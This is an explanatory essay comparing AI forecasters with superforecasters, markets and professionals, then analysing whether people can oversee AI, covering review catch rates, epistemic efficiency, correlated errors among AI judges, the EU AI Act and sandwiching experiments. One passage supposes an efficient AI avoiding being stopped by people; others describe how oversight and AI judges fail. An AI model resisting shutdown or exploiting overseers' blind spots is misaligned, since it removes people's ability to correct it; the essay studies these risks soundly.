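A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates the superforecasters' score. On the 57 resolved market questions, their median forecast had an average squared error of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market price, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A system from Cassi AI scored −0.0220 on later questions, so it ranks slightly higher, although it and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did. The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight.

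In July, Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median overall (*p* = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16).

On market questions, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted score is −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi and −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters. These results are consistent with a modest advantage for either side.

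The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard limited to these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute still describes the overall results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance. It also warns that the comparison with 2024 uses a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

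ForecastBench's published indexes from different months aren't directly comparable. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better, and the conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. As that average rose, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Cassi's August index of 76.6 is therefore better than the superforecasters' result, even though it is lower than their April index.

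### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim within days. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human baseline is frozen, that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, that many of the questions test judgement poorly, and that AI systems may be copying market prices.

The difficulty adjustment is meant to make forecasts from different years comparable, but it compares each side with the market prices of its own time. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin now takes more skill, and less if they have become less accurate. The scores can't show which has happened, because the superforecasters and the newest systems share no questions. Superforecasters in 2026 can also use much better AI than they could in 2024. The parity claim is therefore better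 supported for the superforecasters of 2024 than for those of today.

Good Judgment expects that the results of a single new round would also go out of date. They would if the institute then waited another two years, but regular rounds would keep the comparison current.

The objection about working alone is only partly convincing. Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently outperformed individuals, but ForecastBench's comparator is the median of many people's forecasts. That median captures some of a group's advantage, though not the part that comes from discussion. The AI systems couldn't update their forecasts either, because each entrant submits only one per market question.

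Good Judgment argues that some market questions are really dataset questions and gives two examples: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can rely heavily on sports statistics for the first and climate records for the second. Two examples don't show how common such questions are, however. The same complaint also applies to Good Judgment's own evidence, because it cites superforecasters' success at predicting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, for which data is also abundant.

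### Winning the Cup and losing to four professionals

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Cup, the first an AI has won. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

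Cup entrants earn the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest, and their points add up across questions. This rewards answering every question promptly, which is easy for a bot. Suppose a person earns ten points on each question she answers but has time for only 20 of 50 questions. She finishes with 200 points. A bot that earns five points on each of the 50 finishes with 250, although she did better on every question they both answered.

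The spring 2026 Cup shows how much participation matters. A simple bot run by Metaculus placed 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Everyone who beat the bot was therefore in this smaller group, along with very few of the people it beat.

Luck also affects who finishes first in a large field. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The concession is notable because the author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup. The summer result supports the claim that AI can beat nearly everyone who enters an open forecasting contest. It is weaker evidence about the best forecasters, who may not have entered or may have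 skipped questions.

FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, gives bots and selected professionals the same questions. The professionals, called Pro Forecasters, earn their places through strong records on the site. Since early 2025, Metaculus has chosen the bot team by its members' scores on questions that the professionals don't get, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score is:

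100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the team of ten bots scored −0.26 per question against the ten professionals. The bots would get that score on a question if they gave 69.8% to what happened and the professionals gave 70%. The two-sided *p* was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a lead of roughly six points for either side.

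The bots have caught up quickly. Their score against the professionals was −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025, −20.03 in the second and −1.25 in spring 2026. A score of −20.03 corresponds to the bots giving 57% to an outcome that the professionals gave 70%. In July 2026, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that its professionals led "by a large margin", but that describes the tournaments up to mid-2025.

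FutureEval also avoids some of the problems that Good Judgment identified in ForecastBench. In the spring season, the questions were fresh, and the professionals had three days for each one, could see each other's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes. The professionals still had no clear lead, although Good Judgment's superforecasters, who are different people, might have done better.

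Some individual professionals did much better than the bots. Wilson reports that four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. In the spring, nine of the ten did, although the teams were only 1.25 points apart. The teams may have been so close because combining forecasts helps the bots more. The professionals could read each other's forecasts, so they may have made more of the same mistakes, whereas the bots worked separately.

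The four professionals' lead is impressive, because luck should raise the top scores among hundreds of bots more than the top scores among ten people. But the same four might not beat every bot next season, since luck helped put them ahead this season.

The choice of bots affected the results more than the choice between bots and people. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because taking the median gave weak bots as much weight as strong ones. Against the same ten professionals, AI teams were either level or clearly behind, depending on which bots they included.

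### Can anyone beat the market price?

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 36 cents, traders collectively put the probability at about 36%. The price combines the traders' forecasts, with more weight on those who bet more, and changes as news arrives. ForecastBench uses the term "prediction market" loosely to include Manifold, which uses play money, and Metaculus, which publishes a combined forecast without any betting.

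The market price is no longer a purely human comparator. According to Hindustan Times, the AI company FutureSearch has gained 6% since June by betting $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi where its system disagrees with the price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Such profits don't show that an AI is more accurate than the market overall, since a bettor can skip any question where the market is better informed. The developer's return is also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so luck probably contributed.

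ForecastBench showed the market price to both the AI systems and the superforecasters, so Good Judgment suspects that the AI systems copied it. It notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compares ForecastBench's own simple AI entries with and without access to the price. Their median market index was 51.5 without it, close to the 50 they would have got by answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models did better with the price than without it, but not as well as if they had copied it.

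The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, both well above the score for copying the price. Cassi's system may still start from the price, as some superforecasters did in their written explanations, but it seems to add something to it.

It is harder to determine whether that advantage could be luck. Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average score would vary by chance. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

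The correction is necessary because a test at the usual 95% level has a 2.5% chance of placing an entry above the price when the two are equally good. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might be that close to the price, so luck alone would produce about two that appear to beat it. The test placed two entries above the price, Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (*p* = 0.017).

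The correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k* × 0.05 / 527. A value of 0.004 could pass only if at least 43 entries had small enough values, and hardly any did.

Dominus nevertheless argues that the two results deserve attention without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as a benchmark before anyone knew their scores, but less so for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, so its score may still partly reflect the luck that helped it top a large field.

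Entrants saw a price from ten days before the forecasts were due, but the adjusted scores use the price on the due date, so the summary that nobody beat "the price they were shown" also doesn't quite match what the analysis tested. The newer price was more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0767 against 0.0843. If the older price were used instead, the average adjusted score would improve by about 0.008, so fewer than 442 entries might be significantly worse, and Cassi and the superforecasters would be further ahead. Before any allowance for luck, 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored better than the older price and 34 scored better than the newer one. The newer price is still a reasonable comparison for systems that can search the web, because they could have looked it up.

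The AIA Forecaster, an AI system that AIA Labs at the investment firm Bridgewater described in 2025, matched superforecasters but not market prices. On two ForecastBench rounds, its average squared error was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price produced better forecasts than the price alone.

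The ForecastBench comparison was a *backtest*, a test on events that had already happened, so the system could have come across the answers while searching. The developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 live markets in August 2025, but these were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

Sports forecasts avoid the problem of leaks when they are made before the match is played. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four leading models commit to probabilities before each of the tournament's 104 matches, and used a bookmaker as a comparator. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) describes a Trinity College Dublin project that scores people and AI systems relative to the betting odds. Partway through the tournament, both groups were behind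 the odds, with the AI systems averaging −158 points and the people −725. The gap between people and AI was smaller among those who had predicted more than half of the matches, so participation may have affected this comparison too.

Superforecasters have a better record against markets, according to the company that employs them. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored both on 16 elections the day before the vote. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. (Both figures assume that Mary Peltola wins in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished, but the superforecasters lead either way.)

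The Iowa race accounts for about two-fifths of this difference. The superforecasters gave the winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%, which changes the average by (0.57² − 0.48²) / 16 = 0.006. The superforecasters were also more confident about the Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan. The comparison included no AI, and its 16 races on one day are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated events, because a single national swing could have helped the superforecasters in all three states.

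Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a 92% forecast for an event that happens has a squared error of only 0.0064, so it takes many such decisions to show who is better.

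### Forecasters who use AI

If AI systems forecast as well as the best people, the two together may do better than either alone. In the 2024 experiment *AI-Augmented Predictions*, 991 people answered forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. Those using an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model. A version of the assistant designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from discussing the question rather than from the quality of the advice.

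The experiment didn't select participants for forecasting skill, so it shows how much AI can help ordinary people but not whether it helps superforecasters. The AI it used is also long out of date, and AI assistance has since become normal among professionals. Hindustan Times quotes Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, who treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster. Metaculus acknowledges that its Pro Forecasters also use language models.

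Some of the human experts in FutureEval may therefore have had help from AI, which changes what the near-tie means. If the professionals relied heavily on AI, people with AI did about as well as AI alone, and the people may have contributed little. If they hardly used it, AI has caught up with unaided professionals, who could perhaps pull ahead again by using it more. Metaculus could find out by randomly assigning some professionals to work without AI.

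Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. This should work if a formula combines their forecasts. If a human team and an AI are equally accurate, the average of their forecasts must be more accurate than either unless they always agree, because its squared error is their average squared error minus the variance of the two forecasts. For example, if both have an average squared error of 0.080 and their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, the variance is 0.1² = 0.010 and the combined forecast has an average squared error of 0.070.

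So if AI only matches the superforecasters, that is a good reason to keep them, provided that they still make different mistakes from the AI. The AIA Forecaster's results when combined with the market price show that even a somewhat less accurate partner can help. FutureEval's organisers could measure the benefit of combining forecasts from answers they already have, because the professionals and the bots forecast the same questions. ForecastBench can't be used to do this for the newest systems until superforecasters answer the same questions as those systems.

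Cost may settle the choice between AI and the best forecasters before accuracy does. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Most people who want a forecast would never have hired superforecasters, so their alternative to AI is their own guess. AI systems had overtaken the public median by October 2025, so the unresolved comparisons with professionals and markets hardly matter for these people.

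### What short-term questions leave out

The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and FutureEval's questions are similarly short-term. Governments and companies often need forecasts for five or ten years ahead. Riviere believes people still have an advantage at that range, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this. Backtests can't easily substitute for such a test, because a current model may have learned how the last decade turned out.

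Results from human forecasters suggest that the time horizon matters. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI could match superforecasters at two months, then lose accuracy faster or slower than they do as the horizon lengthens.

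Forecasts of rare events are also difficult to test. Suppose each of many possible disasters has a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 3% has an expected squared error of 0.0291, and one who always says 1% has 0.0295. An insurer who believed the second forecaster would charge a third of the right premium, yet the scores differ by only 0.0004, far less than the superforecasters' margin of 0.0173 over the market. About half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so errors like this could matter in practice without affecting the rankings much.

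Many decisions depend on *conditional forecasts*, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional ones. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

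Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones. If a forecaster gives a crash a 20% chance under one party and 10% under the other, only the forecast for the party that wins can be scored. Even a perfect pair of conditional forecasts may not tell a voter how the election result would affect the chance of a crash. If one party is more likely to win when the economy is already weak, crashes would be more common after its victories even if its policies had no effect. To test whether AI is better than people at predicting a policy's effects, researchers would need cases in which chance decided who got the policy, such as randomised trials whose results nobody has seen yet.

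## Which comparison shows whether people can still oversee an AI?

An overseer sees the AI's answer before deciding what to do about it, so a test of oversight has to measure whether that decision improves on the answer. Most comparisons in medicine, law, coding and forecasting measured how well people did the task themselves, which is a different ability.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A cautious reviewer corrects 6 of its 10 errors but wrongly overturns 3 right answers, so the number of right answers rises to 90 + 6 − 3 = 93. A hasty reviewer also corrects 6 errors but wrongly overturns 9 right answers, so the number falls to 90 + 6 − 9 = 87.

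### When a review helps

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *e* = 1 − *a* its error rate. The reviewer's catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. Then:

accuracy after review = a + e × c − a × f

Review therefore raises accuracy only if the error rate times the catch rate exceeds the accuracy times the false-alarm rate:

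e × c > a × f

Both reviewers have a catch rate of 60%, so e × c is 0.06 for each. The cautious reviewer's false-alarm rate is 3 in 90, so a × f is 0.03. The hasty reviewer's is 9 in 90, so a × f is 0.09. For e × c to exceed a × f on yes-or-no cases, more than half of the answers a reviewer overturned must have been wrong. The cautious reviewer overturned nine answers, of which six were wrong, and the hasty reviewer overturned 15, of which six were also wrong.

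The condition doesn't depend on the reviewer's unaided accuracy. A reviewer who would score 95 alone but approves every answer without reading it leaves the result at 90, while one who would score 70 alone can raise it to 93 by overturning answers only on solid evidence. Unaided accuracy determines the result only if the reviewer ignores the AI and always gives their own answer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls it ironic that the people whose imperfections an AI is meant to overcome end up as its overseers, but their oversight can still work.

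Experiments on AI models that review their own answers also suggest that accuracy doesn't reliably predict the catch rate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model had the highest accuracy, 94%, but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. But the few errors that an accurate model makes are probably harder to correct, and results from three older models are weak evidence about human reviewers.

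A better AI is harder to improve on. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), which studies AI models revising answers, also describes revision by a rate of corrected errors and a rate of spoiled right answers. Rearranging the condition in these terms shows that a review helps only if:

a < c / (c + f)

For the cautious reviewer, the limit is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.033), or about 95%. If the AI's accuracy rose to 99% and the reviewer's rates stayed the same, the reviewer would correct 6 errors in 1,000 cases and change 33 right answers to wrong ones.

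The reviewer could respond by demanding stronger evidence before overturning an answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell wrong answers from right ones and how readily they raise an alarm. Suppose a reviewer gives each answer a suspicion score, and the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for right answers, a mean of 2 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. The table shows the effect of overturning every answer whose score exceeds a threshold.

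| AI's accuracy | Threshold | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 84 | 143 | −59 |
| 90% | 2 | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| 99% | 2 | 5 | 23 | −18 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row. With a suitable threshold, the review always helps a little, but at 99% accuracy it leaves nine of the ten errors in place.

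### Finding, repairing and stopping

On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who overturns a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, but on an open question the reviewer must also know the right answer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) therefore splits the catch rate into the chance of flagging an error and the chance of repairing a flagged one. A reviewer who flags eight of ten errors and repairs three-quarters of those has a catch rate of 60%. Likewise, the false-alarm rate is the chance of flagging a right answer multiplied by the chance of then making it wrong. In that study, an AI that flagged errors became more accurate only when it also received the correct reference value, because it could rarely guess a fact it had never learned.

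A person who can't correct an AI's error may still be able to keep others from acting on it. Suppose acting on a wrong answer causes 20 units of harm, and withholding any answer causes one. If the hasty reviewer withholds the 15 suspicious answers instead of replacing them, this prevents 6 × 20 = 120 units of harm and causes 15. A reviewer whose replacements would make the answers less accurate can therefore still make the system much safer by withholding suspicious answers. Langer and his co-authors likewise define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system.

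### Epistemic efficiency

Even a careful reviewer can't correct an AI's answers if nothing the reviewer knows helps identify the wrong ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a closely related situation *epistemic efficiency*. In his original article on the explanatory website Arbital, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an AI is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict in which direction its estimates are wrong.

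An efficient AI can still make mistakes. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to predict that it will guess 10% too high. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could use any reasoning that led you to expect this overestimate, and would already have corrected its guess.

His main analogy is the price of heavily traded shares. These prices can be badly wrong, and sometimes they fall sharply. But he thinks people are mistaken if they claim they can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the share prices of S&P 500 companies, which are large American firms. If people could reliably predict such a rise, they would buy the shares now and the price would already be higher. He wants us to be at least as sceptical of someone who claims to improve on an efficient AI's estimates as we would be of an uncle who boasts about beating the stock market.

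The definition can be written as an equation. Let X be the true value, A the AI's estimate and I everything the observer knows, including A. The AI is efficient relative to the observer if:

E[X − A | I] = 0

The left side is the average error over all cases that look the same to the observer. Suppose the observer adds a correction, g, worked out from I. The new average squared error is:

E[(X − A − g)²] = E[(X − A)²] − 2E[(X − A)g] + E[g²]

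The middle term is zero because the errors average zero in each kind of case, whatever correction the observer chooses for it. So any nonzero correction makes the estimates less accurate on average. If the AI isn't efficient, and its errors average *b* in some group of cases the observer can recognise, adding *b* to its estimates lowers the average squared error in that group by b².

Given what the observer knows, the AI's average error is then zero, but the observer may still be able to predict whether a forecast is more likely to be too high or too low. If an AI gives a 3% chance to each of 100 disasters and three of them happen, its forecast was slightly too high 97 times and far too low three times. The errors cancel out: 97 × (−0.03) + 3 × 0.97 = 0. An observer who cut the forecast to zero because it was usually too high would make it worse. Yudkowsky describes strategies that profit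 steadily until one huge loss as picking up pennies in front of a steamroller.

### Efficient relative to whom?

An AI can be efficient relative to the median expert and inefficient relative to an assisted team, because the team knows more. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance of serious damage to every bridge with a certain rust stain, and 30% of them have it. An engineer who sees only photographs of the bridges can't improve on that forecast. A team with maintenance records finds that half the bridges have blocked drains, and that 50% of those are seriously damaged, compared with 10% of the rest. The team changes the forecasts to 50% and 10%, which reduces the average squared error by 0.2² = 0.04.

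The reverse can't happen if the team has all of the engineer's information and uses it properly. If the AI's errors average zero in every group of cases the team can distinguish, they also average zero in the larger groups the engineer can distinguish. A result for the best-informed observer therefore holds for everyone who knows less.

Yudkowsky uses chess to make the same point about actions. An AI is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can't think of a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses. He advises ordinary people to assume this of a modern chess program, but makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that people can't detect an engine's systematic mistakes "personally and without machine assistance", which leaves open whether they could detect them with another engine's help.

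An AI that beats experts on average may not be efficient relative to them. In the bridge test, the AI beat the median specialist overall, with 84 right answers, but lost on the steel bridges, 37 to 41. If a specialist who got 41 steel bridges right decided those and the AI decided the rest, together they would get 41 + 47 = 88 right. Anyone who knew about this weakness could predict where the AI needed help.

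For yes-or-no answers, an AI is efficient relative to an observer if it is right at least half the time in every group of cases the observer can recognise. No rule the observer uses to overturn its answers can then raise its accuracy, except by luck. A reviewer who reliably raises the AI's accuracy therefore shows that it isn't efficient relative to them. If the reviewer fails, the AI may still not be efficient, because the reviewer may have had the right information and used it badly.

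A commenter on the Arbital page objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, because the safety problem doesn't fundamentally change when an AI becomes better than people in every way. But the commenter accepts that this threshold affects how hard it is for people to do anything useful. That includes correcting an AI's errors, so efficiency matters more for oversight than for the commenter's broader question.

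Efficiency also doesn't make an AI's goals acceptable. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were instrumentally efficient, nobody could suggest a better way to make paperclips, but people could still see that they didn't want so many and try to stop it. They would need power over the AI to succeed, and an efficient AI trying to keep going would be better than people at finding ways to avoid being stopped.

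### What each comparator shows about oversight

The scores of the median expert and the best individual without aids are only indirect evidence about oversight. An engineer who scores 80 on the bridge test could be right on anywhere from none to all 16 of the cases the AI got wrong. Even if we knew which ones, we wouldn't know whether the engineer could recognise the AI's errors after seeing its answers.

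Unaided scores show that people can oversee an AI when the expert is more accurate than the AI, because the expert could ignore it and still improve the result. Once the AI outperforms the best individual, unaided scores no longer settle whether oversight is possible. They are still useful evidence, since people who know a subject are more likely to notice an absurd answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are usually experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. Someone trained to detect failures might do poorly at the task itself.

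The best evidence about whether oversight is possible at all comes from the strongest group of people testers can assemble, given ample time, good tools, outside information and other AI systems. If this group reliably improves on the AI's answers, oversight is possible on that kind of task. If it can't, less informed reviewers probably can't either. But a failure doesn't prove that oversight is impossible, because a better tool or a different way of organising the group might work.

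To find out whether oversight happens in practice, testers need typical reviewers with their normal workload and time limits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that can stop people from noticing warning signs, including poorly designed interfaces and too little time, attention, motivation or training. A strong group in a well-run experiment may have none of these problems. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some reason for concern, because when the AI alone outperformed people alone, people working with the AI did worse on average than the AI alone.

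Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. The strongest group of reviewers, with a day for each case, corrects 8 of the 10 errors and spoils one right answer, which leaves 97 right. Typical reviewers, with two minutes per case, correct 2 errors and spoil 3 right answers, which leaves 89. Oversight is possible here, but it isn't happening. The employer could give reviewers more time or send the most dangerous cases to a stronger group. If the strongest group also scored 89, those changes would probably waste money, and the employer would have to restrict what the AI may do or find better ways to check it.

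The two tests therefore measure different things, and anyone making a claim about oversight should state which one they are relying on. A company that reports only the strongest group's 97 could imply that its ordinary reviewers are effective, while a critic who reports only the ordinary reviewers' 89 could imply that nobody can supervise the AI.

### Checking can be easier than producing

One might object that even the strongest group's ability to do a task is a misleading guide to whether people can oversee an AI, because people can often check answers they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes only a moment. An AI could outperform every mathematician at finding such numbers, and a schoolchild could still detect every mistake it made.

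Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which is a good reason to have the strongest group review the AI's answers instead of competing with it. It also means that people may still be able to oversee an AI that outperforms them. But checking isn't always easier. To confirm that an AI has listed every defect in a bridge, an inspector has to search for defects that aren't on the list, which may take as long as a full inspection. The AI can make checking easier by supplying evidence with its answer, such as a formal proof or the location of a crack. Testers should therefore measure the catch rate separately for tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks whose answers are not.

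### When the assistant makes the same mistakes

An AI assistant may help reviewers less than its accuracy suggests, because it may make the same errors as the AI under review. Suppose the assistant and the tested AI are each right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they share about one error and disagree on about 18 cases, so a reviewer who investigates every disagreement can find about nine of the tested AI's ten errors. If they share six errors, they disagree on only eight cases, and the reviewer can find at most four errors this way.

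Agreement between the two is also less reassuring in the second scenario. With independent errors, the tested AI is right in 81 of the 82 cases where they agree, or 98.8%. With six shared errors, it is right in 86 of 92, or 93.5%, so a reviewer who expected 98.8% would be overconfident.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in AI models that judge or train other models, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They started from a measure called *error consistency*, which applies the kappa formula to two models' overlap. Overlap is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, their expected overlap is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If they instead share six errors in 100 cases, their observed overlap is 92%, and their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) =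 0.56. The paper's own version, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one study, nine models judged whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without seeing the reference answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explained part of this, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. But the relationship remained significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen scored 41%.

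The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI assistants will become less useful as independent checks just as people need them more. The evidence is only moderately strong because it consists of correlations on multiple-choice tests and the models are now old. Similar models might also make different mistakes on long tasks, which the study didn't cover.

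Another of the study's experiments gives a reason for optimism. Smaller models trained for particular tasks labelled data for larger models to learn from. The larger models started out 4.1 percentage points less accurate than these supervisors and ended up 3.3 points more accurate. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes had differed from their supervisors'. A supervisor can therefore help even a model that is overtaking it, provided the supervisor has knowledge the model lacks.

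Assisted groups can still be the right comparator when their assistant shares errors with the tested AI, but the result depends on which assistant they use. Testers should try assistants from several developers and measure how many errors each shares with the tested AI. They should also record how the group does without an AI assistant, since people who trust the assistant may accept errors they would otherwise catch.

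### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems in Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
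- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 requires overseers to understand the AI and be able to intervene, but not to outperform it, so an AI that beats every expert doesn't automatically violate the article. The article also sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false-alarm rate. The hasty reviewer could understand the system, know about automation bias and have a stop button, yet still make the AI's answers worse.

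The law's purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a test of compliance could measure whether reviewers reduce those risks. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the need for clear standards of effectiveness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision doesn't ensure a better outcome. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that awareness of automation bias is especially hard to enforce, and criticises the law for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems. Bias can also come from the setting where people use a system, such as a workplace that gives reviewers two minutes per case.

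These obligations don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

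Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently rejects 60% of wrong matches, only 0.4² = 16% of wrong matches get past both. If each also rejects 3.3% of right matches, the two together reject about 6.6%. The benefit depends on the two people making different mistakes, so neither should see the other's verdict before giving their own. Showing both the same misleading confidence score could also remove much of the benefit.

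## Can assisted experts still find and correct an AI's errors?

An experiment on oversight needs reviewers who don't know whether the AI is right, and someone who can later determine whether the reviewers were right. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching* that provides both. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts or anything the experts have written, and the experts judge the result at the end. The ordinary people are in the position everyone will be in if AI overtakes the experts, so their results show whether a method of supervision might work then.

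### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of this design. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions, some at professional level. Five others answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with an AI chatbot's help and another 100 without it.

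| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Average participant with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the AI | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

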